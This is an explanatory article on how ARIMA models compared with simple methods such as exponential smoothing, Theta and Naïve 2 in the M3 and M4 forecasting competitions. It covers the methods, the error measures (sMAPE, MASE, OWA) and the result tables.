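# ARIMA in the M3 and M4 forecasting competitions, and what the results say about simple statistical methods

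## The forecasting methods and how their errors are scored

A time series is a sequence of measurements at regular intervals, such as a shop's monthly sales or a country's yearly electricity output. Some forecasting methods use only a series' past values. These range from the simple rule that next month will look like this month to ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average), a general family of statistical models that academics widely adopted in the 1970s. Two large competitions provide most of the evidence on whether ARIMA forecasts better than the simple rule. M3, published in 2000, used 3,003 real series, and M4, held in 2018, used 100,000.

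Statisticians expected ARIMA to forecast better than simple methods, because it contains several of them as special cases and had beaten the large econometric models of the day in early studies. Then Makridakis and Hibon (1979), in *Accuracy of Forecasting*, compared methods on 111 series and found that the simple ones did as well as ARIMA or better. The Royal Statistical Society gave the work a rough reception when they presented it there. Hyndman, in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, quotes the statistician Chris Chatfield, who found it "hard to believe" that ARIMA modelling, done properly, could lose to so many simple methods. Chatfield suspected that the two researchers lacked skill with ARIMA.

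Their answer was a bigger study in which specialists ran their own methods. Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982), in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, collected 1,001 series from firms, industries and national statistics and tried 24 methods on them, counting variants. Forecasters now call this the first M competition. ARIMA modelling took more than an hour per series, so its specialists handled a sample of 111. On that sample its average rank was 0.09 places worse than that of single exponential smoothing, which a computer runs unattended. The organisers' test required a gap of 0.36 places for significance, so the extra expert time brought no detectable improvement in rank. Defenders of ARIMA could still object to the data. *Why didn't Box-Jenkins win (again)* reports that many of the 111 series were very short, had obvious breaks or contained little information.

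In a forecasting competition, the organisers withhold the last values of every series, and the entrants forecast them from the earlier values. In 1982, the organisers withheld the final 6 values of a yearly series, 8 of a quarterly one and 18 of a monthly one. Forecasts are then compared with outcomes at each horizon, the number of periods ahead that a forecast looks. Withholding data matters because a flexible model can fit past values closely without being able to predict later ones. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) reserve the word "competition" for contests in which participants submit their own forecasts. By that standard, the 1979 study was only a forerunner, since its two researchers ran every method themselves.

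### The simple methods

Below, $y_t$ is the value of the series at time $t$, $n$ is the last period with a known value, and $\hat y_{n+h}$ is the forecast for $h$ periods after $n$.

The plainest forecast is that the series will stay at its last value. For monthly or quarterly data this is a poor rule, because December sales say little about January. Naïve 2 repairs it by deseasonalising first, that is, by removing the repeating yearly pattern and restoring it afterwards. The forecaster computes a moving average one year long, divides each value by it, and averages those ratios month by month. This gives each calendar month a seasonal index, $S$. Naïve 2 is then

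$$\hat y_{n+h} = \frac{y_n}{S_n}\, S_{n+h}$$

M4 scores every other method against Naïve 2. Suppose a shop sells 130 units in December, which has a seasonal index of 1.3, and January's index is 0.9. Naïve 2 divides December's sales by 1.3 to get an underlying level of 100, then multiplies by 0.9 to forecast 90 units for January. If a series has no seasonal pattern, every index equals 1 and the forecast is the last observed value.

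Exponential smoothing replaces the last value with an average that gives recent values more weight. The single version keeps a running level, $\ell_t$, and uses it as the forecast for every future period:

$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}, \qquad \hat y_{n+h} = \ell_n$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, the latest value gets a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21, the one before that 0.147, and so on. With $\alpha = 1$, the average equals the last value. In the 1982 study, the computer picked the $\alpha$ that would have given the smallest squared errors in one-step-ahead forecasts of the known history.

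Single smoothing produces a flat line, which will lag behind any series that grows. Holt's version adds a slope, $b_t$, and smooths that too:

$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1}), \quad b_t = \beta(\ell_t-\ell_{t-1}) + (1-\beta)\,b_{t-1}, \quad \hat y_{n+h} = \ell_n + h\,b_n$$

The trouble with Holt's method is that it extends the latest slope for ever. Damped-trend smoothing, which Gardner and McKenzie proposed in 1985, shrinks the slope by a factor $\phi$ (between 0 and 1) at each step ahead:

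$$\hat y_{n+h} = \ell_n + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)\, b_n$$

The updating equations are Holt's with $\phi b_{t-1}$ in place of $b_{t-1}$. The damping makes a large difference at long horizons. With a level of 200 and a slope of 10, Holt's forecast ten periods ahead is 300, while the damped forecast with $\phi = 0.8$ is about 236 and stays below 240 at every horizon. The competitions apply the single, Holt and damped versions to deseasonalised data, as with Naïve 2. M4 also uses the plain average of the three as a benchmark, called Comb.

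The Theta method won M3. Its inventors described it in a way that Hyndman calls highly complicated and confusing, and only in 2003 did Hyndman and Billah show how simple it is. The forecaster fits a straight line with slope $b$ to the deseasonalised history, then builds a second series in which every value lies twice as far from that line as the original did. The forecast is the average of two things: the straight line, extended, and a single-smoothing forecast of the second series. Most of the line cancels out in the averaging. For a series of reasonable length what remains is

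$$\hat y_{n+h} = \ell_n + \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\left(h - 1 + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $\ell_n$ is the ordinary single-smoothing level. So Theta is single exponential smoothing plus half the slope of a fitted straight line. Like damping, it projects a trend but a cautious one. The slope here comes from the whole history, though, where Holt's comes mostly from the recent past.

### ARIMA models

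An ARIMA model has three ingredients, and the notation ARIMA(p,d,q) counts them. The forecaster first differences the series $d$ times, which means replacing it by its period-to-period changes, to remove a trend. Call the result $w_t$; for $d = 1$ it is $y_t - y_{t-1}$. The model then predicts $w_t$ from its own last $p$ values and from the last $q$ forecast errors, $\varepsilon$:

$$w_t = c + \phi_1 w_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p w_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t + \theta_1 \varepsilon_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q \varepsilon_{t-q}$$

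Some books write the $\theta$ terms with minus signs, but the model is the same. Makridakis and Hibon (1997), in *ARMA Models and the Box–Jenkins Methodology*, trace the terms in past values to Yule in 1926, the terms in past errors to Slutsky in 1937, and their combination to Wold in 1938. The models became practical only with the computers of the mid-1960s.

A forecaster sets the unknown future errors to zero, runs the equation forward, and adds each predicted change in turn to the last observed value. For example, if a series has just risen by 8, from 92 to 100, an ARIMA(1,1,0) model with $\phi_1 = 0.5$ and no constant predicts further changes of 4, 2, 1 and so on, each half the one before. The forecasts are therefore 104, 106 and 107, levelling off towards 108.

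The number of differences and the constant $c$ determine the long-run shape of the forecasts, and they matter more for a long forecast than the choice of $p$ and $q$. Without differencing, the forecasts return to the series' historical mean. With one difference and no constant, they level off, as in the example. Adding a constant makes them follow a straight line in the long run, with a slope equal to the average past change. With two differences and no constant, they also end in a straight line, but its slope matches the recent trend.

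For seasonal data the model gets a second set of orders, which work at the distance of a whole year. The usual way to write it uses the backshift operator $B$, where $B y_t = y_{t-1}$ and $B^m y_t = y_{t-m}$, with $m$ the number of periods in a year. An ARIMA(p,d,q)(P,D,Q)$_m$ model is

$$\Phi(B^m)\,\phi(B)\,(1-B^m)^D(1-B)^d\, y_t = c + \Theta(B^m)\,\theta(B)\,\varepsilon_t$$

Here $\phi(B)$ stands for $1 - \phi_1 B - \dots - \phi_p B^p$ and $\theta(B)$ for $1 + \theta_1 B + \dots + \theta_q B^q$, while $\Phi$ and $\Theta$ are the same kind of expression with $P$ and $Q$ terms in $B^m$. The factor $(1-B^m)^D$ is seasonal differencing, which for monthly data with $D = 1$ takes each month's change from the same month a year earlier. In *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, Hyndman and Khandakar (2008) apply their program to monthly visitors to Australia, and it selects an ARIMA(1,0,1)(0,1,2)$_{12}$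 for the logarithm of the series. That model predicts each year-on-year change from the previous month's year-on-year change, the previous month's error, and errors from around one and two years back.

ARIMA is a very large family of models that includes the single, Holt and damped-trend methods above, each with particular orders and coefficients. Choosing the orders for a given series is the hard part.

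### Choosing the orders by hand: the Box–Jenkins method

George Box and Gwilym Jenkins published the standard procedure for ARIMA modelling in a 1970 book, and for years "Box–Jenkins" and "ARIMA" were used almost interchangeably in the literature. In their method, the analyst repeats the modelling steps until a model passes inspection.

The analyst first makes the series stationary, meaning that its average and variability no longer change over time. Taking logarithms evens out swings that grow with the level of the series, and differencing removes wandering or upward movement in the level.

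The next step is identification, which means choosing $p$ and $q$. The analyst plots the autocorrelations, which measure how strongly the series correlates with itself one period earlier, two periods earlier, and so on. A second plot shows the partial autocorrelations, which measure the same thing after removing whatever the shorter lags explain. In theory, if only past values matter, the partial autocorrelations drop to about zero after lag $p$. If only past errors matter, the autocorrelations drop to about zero after lag $q$. When both matter, both plots tail off gradually, and choosing $p$ and $q$ from them takes judgment.

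The computer then estimates the coefficients, usually by minimising the squared errors over the known history, and the analyst checks the residuals, the errors that remain. If the model has captured all the regularity in the series, the residuals should look like white noise, with no correlation from one to the next. If a pattern remains, the analyst tries other orders. The analyst forecasts only with a model that passes this check.

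In the 1982 competition, the specialists used a somewhat simplified version. The only transformation they considered was the logarithm, because they thought a wider search would be too expensive. They strictly followed the principle of parsimony, choosing the model with fewer parameters when two were adequate. At the end, they also checked whether the forecasts seemed reasonable given the history, mainly to choose between models that had both passed.

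Makridakis and Hibon observe that several models will often pass the residual check, and that the procedure gives the analyst no way to tell which of them will forecast best. The problem is worse for seasonal series, because there is almost never enough data to choose the seasonal orders with any confidence.

### Choosing the orders by program: auto.arima

Spending an hour on each series is impractical for a company with a thousand products or a contest with 100,000 series. Makridakis and Hibon found that an automatic Box–Jenkins program was about as accurate as the specialists' hand-made models on the 111 series of the 1982 sample. Jenkins had disliked automatic modelling, insisting in a 1974 discussion that "model building is best done by the human brain". The comparison is relevant to the later competitions because their ARIMA entries came from automatic programs. M3 had several, including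 one from the commercial package Forecast Pro, which was restricted to ARIMA models and listed as "B-J automatic".

Today the best-known program for choosing an ARIMA model automatically is auto.arima, a function that Hyndman and Khandakar wrote for the statistical language R. It uses statistical tests to choose how many times to difference the series and a search to choose the rest of the model.

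1. For seasonal data, the program first decides whether to take a seasonal difference. The 2008 version used a formal test for a changing seasonal pattern; according to the change log in CRAN's *forecast 8.24.0* (CRAN is the public archive of R software), versions since 8.3 use a measure of how strong the seasonality is.
2. It then chooses $d$ with a unit-root test. A series has a unit root when shocks to it never fade, as in a random walk, and such a series needs differencing. The program applies the KPSS test, differences the series if the test finds a unit root, and tests again, stopping at two differences.
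3. With $d$ fixed, it fits four starting models: (0,d,0), (1,d,0), (0,d,1) and (2,d,2), with matching seasonal terms if the data are seasonal. The one with the lowest AICc, a score explained below, becomes the current model.
4. It tries the neighbours of the current model, raising or lowering $p$ and $q$ by one, separately and together, and adding or dropping the constant. For seasonal data it varies $P$ and $Q$ in the same way. A neighbour with a lower AICc takes over as the current model.
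5. It repeats the fourth step until no neighbour scores lower.

Hyndman and Khandakar prefer the KPSS test for the second step because they believe that too much differencing harms forecasts and makes prediction intervals too wide. Most unit-root tests assume a unit root exists unless there is strong evidence against it, which biases the result towards more differencing. The KPSS test instead assumes there is no unit root.

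The AICc, or corrected Akaike information criterion, is a way of trading fit against complexity:

$$\text{AICc} = -2\log L + 2k + \frac{2k(k+1)}{T-k-1}$$

$L$ is the likelihood, which measures how probable the fitted model makes the data; $k$ is the number of estimated parameters, including the variance of the errors; and $T$ is the number of observations left after differencing. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the other two rise with every extra parameter. The third term corrects for short series and can be large. For 55 yearly figures on US electricity generation, auto.arima chose an ARIMA(2,1,2) with a constant, which has six parameters. The second term adds 12 and the correction adds only 1.8. For the same model on a series of 14 values, the length of the shortest in M3, the second term would still add 12 but the correction would add 14, and auto.arima would almost certainly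 choose a smaller model. The program needs the separate tests to choose $d$ because each round of differencing changes the data that the likelihood describes, so the AICc cannot be used to compare different values of $d$.

The stepwise search is a shortcut that can miss the best model. Even with $p$ and $q$ no higher than 3 and $P$ and $Q$ no higher than 1, a seasonal series has 480 candidate models, and the search tries only a small fraction of them. *8.7 ARIMA modelling in R*, a section of the textbook *Forecasting: Principles and Practice*, models an index of electrical equipment orders both by hand and with the program. In the manual analysis, the partial autocorrelations suggested an ARIMA(3,1,0), and a comparison with neighbouring models led to an ARIMA(3,1,1) with a slightly lower AICc. The program chose the (3,1,0) on its default settings, and found the (3,1,1) only after the user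 switched off its numerical approximations. The difference is tiny in this case. In practice, it matters more that the program does not check a plot for odd values or check the residuals at the end.

The same R package includes ETS, a program that chooses among exponential smoothing models. Five kinds of trend and three kinds of seasonality give fifteen methods, each with two possible kinds of random error, for 30 models in all. ETS fits those that suit the data and keeps the one with the best information criterion. For the electricity series, which ends in 2003, it chose a version of Holt's method whose forecasts rise by 52 billion kilowatt-hours a year, close to the recent slope. The ARIMA model had a long-run slope of 66 billion, close to the average over half a century. The ETS and ARIMA forecasts for 2013 were 4,371 and 4,529 billion kilowatt-hours, a difference of less than 4%.

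### Scoring the forecasts

To rank methods over thousands of series, the organisers need an error measure that does not depend on units. Otherwise, series with values in the millions would outweigh those with values in the dozens. The 1982 study mainly used percentage errors, which divide each error by the actual value. An actual value near zero makes the percentage very large, and the organisers had to leave out a few series with average errors above 1,000%.

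M3 used the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, or sMAPE, which divides each absolute error by the mean of the actual value and the forecast. Averaged over $H$ forecasts and expressed in per cent, it is

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{|y_{n+h}-\hat y_{n+h}|}{(y_{n+h}+\hat y_{n+h})/2}$$

For positive data this can never exceed 200%, though it has defects of its own. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, recommended against every measure that the first M competition and M3 had used, and proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. It compares the forecast errors with the size of the series' ordinary movements:

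$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}|y_{n+h}-\hat y_{n+h}|}{\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{n}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}$$

The denominator of the MASE is the average error that a no-change forecast would have made within the known history. For monthly data $m$ is 12, so "no change" means the same value as a year earlier; for yearly data $m$ is 1. A good method can still have a MASE above 1. With yearly data, the denominator measures errors one year ahead, while the forecasts in the numerator can be for up to six years ahead, where any method does worse.

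M4 combined the two into one official score, the overall weighted average or OWA, which sets each measure against the result for Naïve 2:

$$\text{OWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{\text{Naïve 2}}}+\frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{Naïve 2}}}\right)$$

Suppose a method forecasts 105 and 100, the true values turn out to be 100 and 110, and the average past change in the series was 4. The absolute errors are 5 and 10. For the sMAPE, 5 divided by 102.5 is 4.9% and 10 divided by 105 is 9.5%, which average to 7.2%. For the MASE, the mean error of 7.5 divided by 4 gives 1.875. If Naïve 2 scored 8.0% and 2.0 on the same values, the ratios are 0.90 and 0.94, and their average, the OWA, is 0.92. An OWA below 1 means the method did better than Naïve 2, and here its errors were about 8% smaller.

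To compute the OWA, the M4 competition first averages the sMAPE and the MASE over all series, separately for the method and for Naïve 2, and then takes the ratios. Averaging a separate OWA for each series could give a different result. Suppose a method has sMAPEs of 1% and 30% on two series, while Naïve 2 has 2% and 20%. The ratios for the two series are 0.5 and 1.5, which average 1, but the ratio of the averages is 15.5 / 11, or 1.41. The M4 rule therefore gives more weight to series that are hard to forecast.

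The M4 organisers also asked for prediction intervals, which are ranges that should contain the future value with a stated probability. According to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page, they compared the share of outcomes inside the intervals with a target of 95%. An interval's width depends heavily on the model. For US electricity generation in 2013, the smoothing model's 95% interval ran from 3,012 to 5,730 billion kilowatt-hours, while the ARIMA model's, based on the same 55 observations, ran from 4,172 to 4,887.

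## ARIMA in the M3 competition

M3 repeated the earlier competitions on a larger scale. *The M3-Competition* (Makridakis and Hibon, 2000) compared 24 methods on 3,003 series. According to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page, Makridakis and Hibon wanted more outside participants than before, particularly neural network researchers.

The organisers filled quotas so that the collection would cover many types of data. The International Institute of Forecasters, which hosts the data, counts 828 "micro" series (on single firms or products, for example), 731 on national economies, 519 on industries, 413 on demographics, 308 on finance and 204 of other types. The mix differs by frequency. Demographic series make up 38% of the yearly data but 8% of the monthly data, so comparing yearly with monthly results partly means comparing different subjects.

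The M3 organisers set a minimum series length for each frequency so that every participant would have enough history to build a model (quoted in OpenML, 2024).

| Interval | Series | Shortest history | Median history | Periods to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 645 | 14 | 19 | 6 |
| Quarterly | 756 | 16 | 44 | 8 |
| Monthly | 1,428 | 48 | 115 | 18 |
| Other | 174 | 60 | 63 | 8 |

All the values are positive, and the organisers replaced any negative forecast with zero, which kept the percentage errors meaningful. They used five accuracy measures, of which the main one was the average sMAPE. The others were the median of the same percentage errors, each method's average rank, the share of cases in which a method beat a reference method, and the median relative absolute error, which divides a method's error by that of a no-change forecast.

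### The ARIMA entries

Seven of the 24 entries used ARIMA or closely related models. All seven came from automatic programs, so M3 did not test how well a skilled analyst could have forecast the same series with these models.

People who cite ARIMA's result in M3 usually mean the entry called B-J automatic. The Forecast Pro package produced this entry using only ARIMA models, though it normally chooses among several kinds. Forecast Pro also competed under its own name without that restriction, so comparing the two entries is close to a controlled test of how much the restriction reduced accuracy.

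Autobox, another commercial package, had three entries. In *R vs Autobox vs ForecastPro vs …*, a post on his blog Hyndsight, Hyndman objects that competitions do not normally allow multiple entries because they lead to overfitting on the test data. A vendor with three sets of forecasts can advertise the best one, even if it was best only by chance.

Mélard and Pasteels (2000) entered TSE-AX, an expert system (a program that applies rules modelled on an expert's reasoning). They ran it with and without intervention analysis, which adds terms to an ARIMA model for one-off events such as a strike or a permanent jump in level. They found outliers troublesome near the end of the known history. If the last value or two look odd, it is hard to tell whether the series has moved to a new level or will soon return to the old one, and the two possibilities lead to very different forecasts.

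The last of the seven, ARARMA, was Nigel Meade's entry. The statistician Emanuel Parzen had proposed the procedure as an alternative to the Box–Jenkins method. Instead of differencing the series, the forecaster fits an autoregression to it and then models the residuals. *A note on the robust trend and ARARMA methodologies* (2000) reports that ARARMA had the lowest mean percentage error at the longer horizons of the first M competition.

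### How accurate they were

*Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) reprints the sMAPE of seven M3 methods at each horizon. The table also includes the published averages for the commercial programs, taken from Hyndman's post. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Method | All horizons | 1 ahead | 6 ahead | 8 ahead | 18 ahead |
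|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 13.0 | 8.4 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 18.2 |
| Forecast Pro | 13.2 | – | – | – | – |
| ForecastX | 13.5 | – | – | – | – |
| Damped trend | 13.6 | 8.8 | 14.3 | 12.5 | 18.9 |
| **B-J automatic** | **14.0** | **9.2** | **14.8** | **13.0** | **19.3** |
| Neural network | 14.1 | 9.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 19.6 |
| Single smoothing | 14.4 | 9.5 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 19.4 |
| Autobox2 | 14.4 | – | – | – | – |
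| Holt | 14.6 | 9.0 | 15.8 | 13.9 | 20.2 |
| Autobox1 | 15.2 | – | – | – | – |
| Autobox3 | 15.3 | – | – | – | – |
| Naïve 2 | 15.5 | 10.5 | 15.9 | 14.5 | 20.7 |

B-J automatic's average error was about a tenth smaller than Naïve 2's. It was more accurate than single smoothing and Holt's method but less accurate than damped-trend smoothing, all three of which are special cases of ARIMA. Theta's average error was one percentage point lower than B-J automatic's. Forecast Pro's error rose by 0.8 points when it could use only ARIMA models, which suggests that its other models were more accurate on many of the series.

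ARIMA's shortfall against damped-trend smoothing hardly changes with the horizon, staying between 0.2 and 0.5 points at all ten horizons that Makridakis and colleagues list. Its shortfall against Theta is 0.8 points at one period ahead, peaks at 1.6 at fifteen, and is 1.1 at eighteen. Because all errors grow with the horizon, the relative shortfall against Theta shrinks from about 10% at one period ahead to 6% at eighteen. Holt's method is slightly better than B-J automatic one period ahead but a full point worse by the sixth, which is consistent with its extending the latest slope indefinitely.

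All the methods seem to become more accurate between the sixth and eighth periods because the mix of series in the average changes. The yearly series have only six values to forecast, so they drop out after the sixth period, and only the monthly series remain after the eighth.

### Yearly, quarterly and monthly series

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Benítez (2014), in *Bagging Exponential Smoothing Methods using STL Decomposition and Box-Cox Transformation*, went back to the original forecasts and computed the errors of 22 of the 24 entries separately for each frequency. They left out the 174 "other" series and the two TSE-AX entries. These are some of their average sMAPEs:

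| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 17.0 | 9.0 | 13.9 |
| Forecast Pro | 17.3 | 9.8 | 13.9 |
| Damped trend | 17.4 | 9.4 | 14.6 |
| **B-J automatic** | **17.7** | **10.3** | **14.8** |
| Single smoothing | 17.8 | 9.7 | 15.3 |
| Naïve 2 | 17.9 | 10.0 | 16.9 |
| ARARMA | 18.4 | 10.2 | 15.8 |
| Autobox2 | 16.6 | 10.0 | 15.7 |
| Autobox1 | 21.6 | 11.0 | 15.8 |
| Autobox3 | 20.9 | 11.2 | 16.6 |

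On monthly series, B-J automatic ranked seventh of the 22 methods and was clearly more accurate than Naïve 2. On yearly series it ranked twelfth, with almost no advantage over Naïve 2, and on quarterly series it ranked seventeenth and was slightly less accurate than Naïve 2. Its good result on monthly data may be partly due to series length, since the typical monthly series had 115 values for choosing and estimating a model and the typical yearly series had only 19. Length cannot fully explain the differences, though, because B-J automatic ranked lower on quarterly series than on yearly ones, even though the quarterly series were longer.

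The quarterly result also depends on the measure. By average rank, B-J automatic was seventh of the 22, well ahead of Naïve 2, and its MASE was lower too (1.19 against 1.24). It probably did well on most quarterly series but missed badly on a few. A huge miss can raise the average error a lot, but it counts as only one last place in the ranking. On yearly series, B-J automatic did worse by average rank than by average error, placing only sixteenth by rank.

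Damped-trend smoothing was still better than B-J automatic at all three frequencies on average sMAPE, MASE and average rank. It is less clear that exponential smoothing in general was better. Bergmeir and colleagues also ran ETS, the program that chooses among smoothing models. Its average sMAPE on yearly series was 18.7%, worse than both B-J automatic and Naïve 2, but it beat B-J automatic on the quarterly and monthly data.

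The yearly column also shows why Hyndman objected to the three Autobox entries. Autobox2 had the third-lowest error of the 22, while Autobox1 and Autobox3 had the two highest. Autobox2's result alone would make the package look excellent for yearly data, but a user choosing a version before the competition could not have known which to pick.

ARARMA did not repeat its earlier success. Its average error was higher than Naïve 2's on yearly and quarterly data, and it ranked seventeenth of the 22 methods on monthly data.

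### What the organisers concluded

Makridakis and Hibon held that M3 confirmed the four conclusions of the first competition, which the University of Nicosia's *M1 competition* page lists. The first is that complex methods do not necessarily forecast better than simple ones. The others are that the ranking of the methods changes with the accuracy measure, that an average of several methods generally does better than the individual methods, and that a method's accuracy depends on the forecast horizon.

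B-J automatic beat Naïve 2 at every listed horizon, by 0.9 to 1.9 points. On the overall average, it was level with the neural network and ahead of two of the three standard smoothing methods. The conclusion about complexity therefore does not mean that ARIMA forecast badly. A company that had used it instead of a no-change forecast would usually have gained accuracy.

The results suggest that ARIMA's extra complexity did not improve its forecasts. Damped-trend smoothing, which uses one form of model and a few coefficients, with no search over orders, was more accurate. The margin was small, about 0.4 points on an error of 14, and M3's first report had no significance tests, though a follow-up, *The M3 Competition* (2005), later supplied them. Even so, a small margin does not help the case for ARIMA, because a more complex method has to be more accurate to justify its use. With an automatic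 program, the main drawbacks of the complexity are longer computing time and a model that is harder to explain.

This applies to the ARIMA software of the late 1990s. A better program for choosing the orders might have closed the gap, and others could test that because the organisers released the withheld values.

### Rerunning M3 with newer software

Hyndman ran auto.arima and ETS on all 3,003 series and recalculated the scores of the main commercial entries in the same way.

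| Method | sMAPE, recalculated | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Theta | 12.76 | 1.39 |
| Forecast Pro | 13.06 | 1.47 |
| ETS | 13.07 | 1.43 |
| ForecastX | 13.09 | 1.42 |
| auto.arima | 13.57 | 1.45 |
| B-J automatic | 13.72 | 1.54 |
| Autobox2 | 13.82 | 1.51 |

On sMAPE, auto.arima was only slightly better than B-J automatic. On MASE, the improvement was large enough to put it ahead of Forecast Pro. ETS and Theta were more accurate than auto.arima on both measures, but a simple average of the ETS and auto.arima forecasts had an sMAPE of 12.77, level with Theta.

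Small differences in this table deserve little weight. In Hyndman's earlier blog post, auto.arima had an sMAPE of 13.85 and a MASE of 1.47, which put it behind B-J automatic on sMAPE and level with Forecast Pro on MASE. Its sMAPE has since improved by 0.28 points, presumably because of changes in the R package, and that improvement is larger than the gap between auto.arima and B-J automatic in the table. The original entrants also forecast without knowing the outcomes, whereas developers of forecasting software since 2000 could test it on the M3 data as they wrote it.

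The recalculated sMAPEs are mostly lower than the published ones, and Hyndman says he does not know why. *Automatic Forecasting of the M3 Data* (2015), from the makers of the rival statistics package EViews, matched Hyndman's figures and also failed to reproduce the published ones. Much of the difference seems to come from weighting. Hyndman's code first averages the errors within each series, so every series counts equally. If every forecast counts equally, a monthly series, with its 18 forecasts, has three times the weight of a yearly one. Reweighting the results by frequency in this way raises B-J automatic's sMAPE from 13.72 to 14.0 and brings six of the seven recalculated entries, all but Autobox3, within a tenth of a point of their published figures. Monthly series would then carry about 69% of the weight in the published averages, although they make up only 48% of the collection. This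 would slightly exaggerate B-J automatic's advantage over Naïve 2, which was largest on monthly data.

EViews also ran its own automatic ARIMA and ETS routines, with results very close to Hyndman's. ETS was more accurate on average, but it beat ARIMA on only a slight majority of the series. The average is therefore a weak guide to which method will do better on any one series.

Two further reruns used ARIMA programs that government statisticians rely on for seasonal adjustment, the removal of seasonal patterns from published figures. These programs do more than auto.arima to clean the data. They look for outliers and sudden shifts in level, and test whether to take logarithms.

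Njimi and Mélard's *An Empirical Comparison between Two Automatic Procedures for Time Series* compared TRAMO, a program from the Bank of Spain, with an improved version of TSE-AX on the 2,829 yearly, quarterly and monthly series. It split the results by type of data and horizon and tested each difference. The two programs differed by at most about 2.5 points, and only six differences were significant at the 5% level. Three of the six were in micro data, where TRAMO did better. Errors depended far more on the type of data than on the program. One month ahead, TRAMO's average error was 24.6% on micro series and 3.0% on macroeconomic series.

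Njimi and Mélard remark that both programs appeared better than the original M3 competitors on yearly data, though they acknowledge running them after the competition. The comparison was probably uneven. Their figures at the longest horizon, combined across types of data, give TRAMO errors of 17.7% on yearly series, 10.2% on quarterly and 15.6% on monthly, and TSE-AX errors of 18.3%, 10.8% and 15.5%. These look like averages over all horizons up to the longest, because an error of 15.6% for the eighteenth month alone would be far below Theta's 18.2%. If they are averages, TRAMO is level with B-J automatic on yearly and quarterly data and behind it on monthly data, where B-J automatic's error is 14.8%. Theta beats both TRAMO and TSE-AX at every frequency.

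The other program was X-13, which the US Census Bureau distributes. Free Range Stats' *X13-SEATS-ARIMA as an automated forecasting tool* (2015) reports a test of X-13 on all 3,003 series with nearly default settings. X-13 failed to produce a model for 412 of them, or 14%, while auto.arima produced one for every series. Some failures occurred because X-13 chose the wrong number of differences. Others came from the calendar features that make X-13 useful to statistical offices. It could not estimate the effect of trading days for some short series, and it rejected series with made-up dates before the year 1000.

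On the remaining series, X-13 was slightly worse than auto.arima on MASE and slightly better on percentage errors, so its handling of outliers and holidays brought no clear gain. The blog post says those features had been expected to help, and concludes that X-13 is a tool for specialists who check each model and can step in when the automatic choice fails.

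## ARIMA in the M4 competition

In M3, ARIMA was slightly less accurate than damped-trend smoothing, and a different collection of series could easily have reversed their order. M4 tested the same methods on 100,000 series, more than thirty times as many, which its organisers drew at random from a database of 900,000. Forecasters had from 1 January to 31 May 2018 to submit their forecasts. The prize money was €27,000, according to the University of Nicosia.

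*Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) lists the size and horizon of each group of series. *Forecasting with sktime* (Löning and Király, 2020) gives the median lengths.

| Interval | Series | Shortest history | Median history | Periods to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 13 | 29 | 6 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 16 | 88 | 8 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 42 | 202 | 18 |
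| Weekly | 359 | 80 | 934 | 13 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 93 | 2,940 | 14 |
| Hourly | 414 | 700 | 960 | 48 |

Yearly, quarterly and monthly series make up 95% of the collection, so they largely decide every overall score. Their histories are longer than in M3, with a median of 202 known values for monthly series instead of 115. This should help methods that choose and estimate a model for each series. Financial series make up about a quarter of the collection, up from a tenth in M3. The organisers removed the names of the series and withheld their starting dates, so entrants could not use what they knew about a particular industry or a past recession.

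### The 61 methods

*The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020), the main report on the competition, compares 61 methods. According to *M4-methods* (Mcompetitions), the organisers' public archive of data and code, these were 49 valid submissions, ten benchmarks and two standards for comparison.

Three of the ten benchmarks are no-change forecasts. One repeats the last value, one repeats the value from the same season a year earlier, and the third is Naïve 2. Single, Holt and damped-trend exponential smoothing, the average of those three (Comb), and Theta are another five. The last two are small, basic neural networks. Two automatic programs in R, auto.arima and ETS, are separate standards for comparison.

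The M4 organisers produced the plain ARIMA forecasts themselves, using a free program that anyone could run, so nobody entered these forecasts to win a prize. This avoids the problem of M3's three Autobox entries. Like M3, though, M4 does not show what a skilled analyst could have achieved with ARIMA by working on each series.

### ARIMA's overall score

Löning and Király reran the benchmarks and the ARIMA standard in Python and recorded how far each result was from the published one. The published scores in the table were calculated by removing those differences from the rerun results, and are accurate to within about 0.001 on the OWA. The winner's sMAPE and MASE come from *M4 forecasting competition* (2026), where Mallona recalculated them from the submitted forecasts.

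| Method | sMAPE (%) | MASE | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl's hybrid (winner) | 11.37 | 1.536 | 0.821 |
| Theta | 12.31 | 1.696 | 0.897 |
| Comb | 12.55 | 1.663 | 0.898 |
| **ARIMA** | **12.67** | **1.666** | **0.903** |
| Damped trend | 12.66 | 1.683 | 0.907 |
| Holt | 13.77 | 1.772 | 0.971 |
| Single smoothing | 13.09 | 1.885 | 0.975 |
| Naïve 2 | 13.56 | 1.912 | 1.000 |

ARIMA's errors were about 10% smaller than Naïve 2's. It was more accurate than each of the three smoothing methods but slightly less accurate than their average, Comb. *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) reports that sixteen methods beat Comb, so ARIMA finished eighteenth at best among the 61 methods.

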